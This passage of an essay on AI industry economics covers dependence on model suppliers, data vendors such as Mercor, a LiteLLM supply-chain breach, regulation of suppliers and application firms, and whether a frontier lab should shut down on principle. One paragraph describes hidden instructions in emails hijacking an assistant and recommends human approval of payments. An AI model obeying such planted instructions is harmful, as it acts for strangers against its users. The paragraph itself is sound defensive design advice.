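A price rise that wipes out the dependent firm's profit takes about a quarter of the profit of the firm using an open model. This assumes the open model is good enough for most of the work, which is more plausible for sorting documents than for writing difficult software. A firm with $5 million in revenue couldn't make the same investment, since the extra staff alone would cost twice what it earns. It can best protect itself more cheaply, by keeping its data in a reusable form, regularly testing a second supplier's model, and asking for a long notice period.

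### Toolmakers with few customers

Companies that sell tools or data to developers have the opposite problem, because their customers hold the power. Mercor supplies training data made by lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts. It had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. According to financial documents seen by The Information, about 91 percent of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models on which others build. In *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein warns that one of Mercor's biggest customers might switch to a rival.

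Large customers have changed their plans suddenly. Shortly before the 2025 holidays, Mercor closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. According to Futurism, one contractor said they had heard it would continue until the end of the year. Palazzolo writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that data companies are important but "not absolutely crucial", and that laboratories have occasionally cut their spending on them.

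A toolmaker that serves several rivals is also an attractive target for hackers, and a developer that spends heavily on protecting its own methods can still lose them through a supplier with weaker security. In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The compromised versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but they affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which lost roughly four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the theft may have exposed how several laboratories choose data and train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with the company.

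Mercor's revenue kept growing fast despite these setbacks. So far, it seems to depend more on laboratories' total spending than on any single laboratory. Growth would slow if the laboratories all cut back together, for example because models could produce the same training data themselves.

Ownership can hurt a toolmaker as much as an application firm, because selling a large stake to one laboratory can drive away the others. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave the data company Scale AI in 2025 after Meta invested in it, because rival laboratories feared that their secrets would leak. A founder who plans to sell to a laboratory should assume that the company will lose some of its revenue.

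### Whether rules should fall on suppliers or on application firms

Whether regulators target suppliers ("upstream") or application firms ("downstream") affects how attractive it is to specialise. Qian and colleagues studied competition policy and subsidies using a mathematical model of one supplier and two competing application firms. The supplier charges for fine-tuning and for each use of the fine-tuned AI model. The application firms pay to prepare their own data, then compete for consumers on price and quality.

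| Policy | Consumers | Supplier | Application firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition between application firms | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive | Profit can rise or fall | Profit can rise |
| Subsidies for computing | Gain only if those costs are low | Profit can rise | Profit can rise |
| More competition on quality, for example through honest disclosure | Always gain | Profit rises | Profit falls |

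Lower prices can hurt consumers by reducing a firm's incentive to improve its product. Suppose extra fine-tuning would cost a firm $2 million and attract 300,000 customers. At a profit of $10 per customer, the fine-tuning would bring in $3 million, so the firm would do it. If price competition cut the profit to $6, it would bring in only $1.8 million, and the firm would leave the product as it is. If the fine-tuning cost $4 million, the firm wouldn't do it at either profit level, so price competition would only lower what consumers pay. The example leaves out the supplier's response, which the full model includes.

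Qian and colleagues also found that cheaper computing raises the supplier's profit but may lower the profits of application firms. This weakens part of the case for specialising, because better and cheaper models help an application firm's competitors as much as the firm itself, and the gain may go to consumers and the supplier.

That research didn't cover safety rules, but similar reasoning applies to them. If 1,000 application firms use one model, a $20 million test of its ability to help with biological weapons costs $20,000 per firm when the supplier does it once. If each firm had to do its own version for $200,000, the total would be $200 million, and the smallest firms would struggle to pay. The supplier should therefore test the model's general abilities. It will probably pass on much of its monitoring cost in its prices.

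The supplier can't test everything, though, because it doesn't know when a firm has connected the model to a hospital's records or designed it to act as a teenager's girlfriend. The application firm does know, and it can change the product most cheaply. A duty to publish reliable results of such tests would resemble the competition on quality in Qian and colleagues' model. If the resemblance holds, consumers would gain and application firms would earn less, so suppliers might support the duty more willingly than application firms would.

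### The duties that remain

Under California's SB 53, a firm that only builds on other companies' models isn't a frontier developer, however capable its product. Under EU law, however, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

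This rule measures how much of the work is new, which is a poor guide to danger. The adapter in the earlier example stayed under the limit only because the very capable model it modified had taken so much computing power to train. If it had spent the same 10^24 FLOP on a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have become the provider, because that model took only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the limit is a third of that, or 9 × 10^23. Its duties would at least be modest, because they cover only the modification, and a provider of a model without systemic risk mainly has to document it, respect copyright and summarise the training data.

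Other laws depend on what the product does. The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, whichever model they use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws matter far more to a company like Character.AI than any compute threshold.

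Even without a legal duty, an application firm has to test the whole product with its own tools, data and instructions. Google's Big Sleep showed that tools can give a model abilities that a supplier's tests of the bare model would miss. The firm should repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model. For a short task such as summarising a contract, even a small firm can afford the roughly 3,000 trials without a serious error needed to show that such errors happen in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

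An application's design also determines how much damage a model's mistake can do. Hidden instructions can sometimes hijack even GPT-6 Astra, so an email assistant built on it will occasionally follow instructions in a stranger's message. If the assistant can only draft replies, the result is an embarrassing draft, but if it can also pay invoices, the firm needs a person to approve each payment, or at least a low payment limit.

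How much monitoring an application firm has to do depends on where the model runs. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier can look for misuse across all its customers, while the application firm handles complaints and errors that only someone who knows the trade would notice. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to do both jobs. It avoids a supplier's prices and terms but also loses the supplier's filters, which it must replace if its product could help someone cause serious harm.

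### Leaving because the work is too dangerous

All the companies above left or changed direction for commercial reasons. Some critics want a frontier company to leave on principle, by closing and announcing that powerful AI could end the human race and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe.

The critics think that a company would do more good by shutting itself down than by racing while doing some safety research on the side. The usual objection is that somebody else would build the same thing. The critics reply that governments could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut itself down out of fear. Several developers have also said they might prefer to slow down if their rivals weren't racing ahead, and one company's exit would show them that restraint is possible. The critics admit that an exit probably wouldn't lead to good regulation by itself.

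The company's own safety research would end, which would be a real loss. One answer is to spend the entire budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. Researchers can do a lot with existing models and could negotiate access to other companies' new ones, as Apollo and METR already do. Their difficulties with short deadlines and withheld evidence show how much outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation.

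A company could also stop training new models and keep selling the ones it has. In 2025, about 60 percent of Anthropic's computing costs were for research and training. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, stopping would have saved around $6 billion and turned a small operating loss into a profit of more than $5 billion. But Anthropic would still owe the $69.8 billion that falls due by the end of next September, about as much as a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If it rented its spare chips to rivals to cover the bill, it would help them train new models.

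The company's revenue wouldn't last either, because customers would soon find an open-weight model that was just as good at a lower price. A halt would remove the risk of accidents with new models inside the company, but it would still need its security staff and most of its monitoring to deal with misuse and theft.

Anthropic argues that it does more good by staying at the frontier. Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers build and test their models, so he rejects the view that those odds are fixed. Anthropic's founders believed that the existence of a careful company could lower the total risk, which is the purpose of Amodei's "Race to the Top". He also expects well-designed AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

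Some evidence supports this. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord, signed later that month, encouraged similar steps across the industry. But every company was under pressure after the July attack, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Any benefit also has to outweigh how much another well-funded competitor speeds up the race, which nobody has measured.

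Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others, only less strongly. If so, Anthropic could fall some way behind and keep part of its influence, so the need to set an example doesn't justify matching every rival release. That need is a better argument against closing altogether, since a company with no products or jobs to offer has little to attract customers or recruits.

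The law probably wouldn't force Anthropic to continue frontier development, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. OpenAI's position is less clear, although a nonprofit with a duty to benefit humanity still owns a large part of the company.

The two sides disagree most about how governments would react if a leading company closed as a warning, which none has done. Much would depend on which company it was. People would have to take Anthropic's or OpenAI's reasons seriously if it closed while it was ahead, but most would assume that a struggling company had run out of money and was using principle as an excuse. A developer could make its warning more believable by publishing, while it was still doing well, the evidence that would make it stop.
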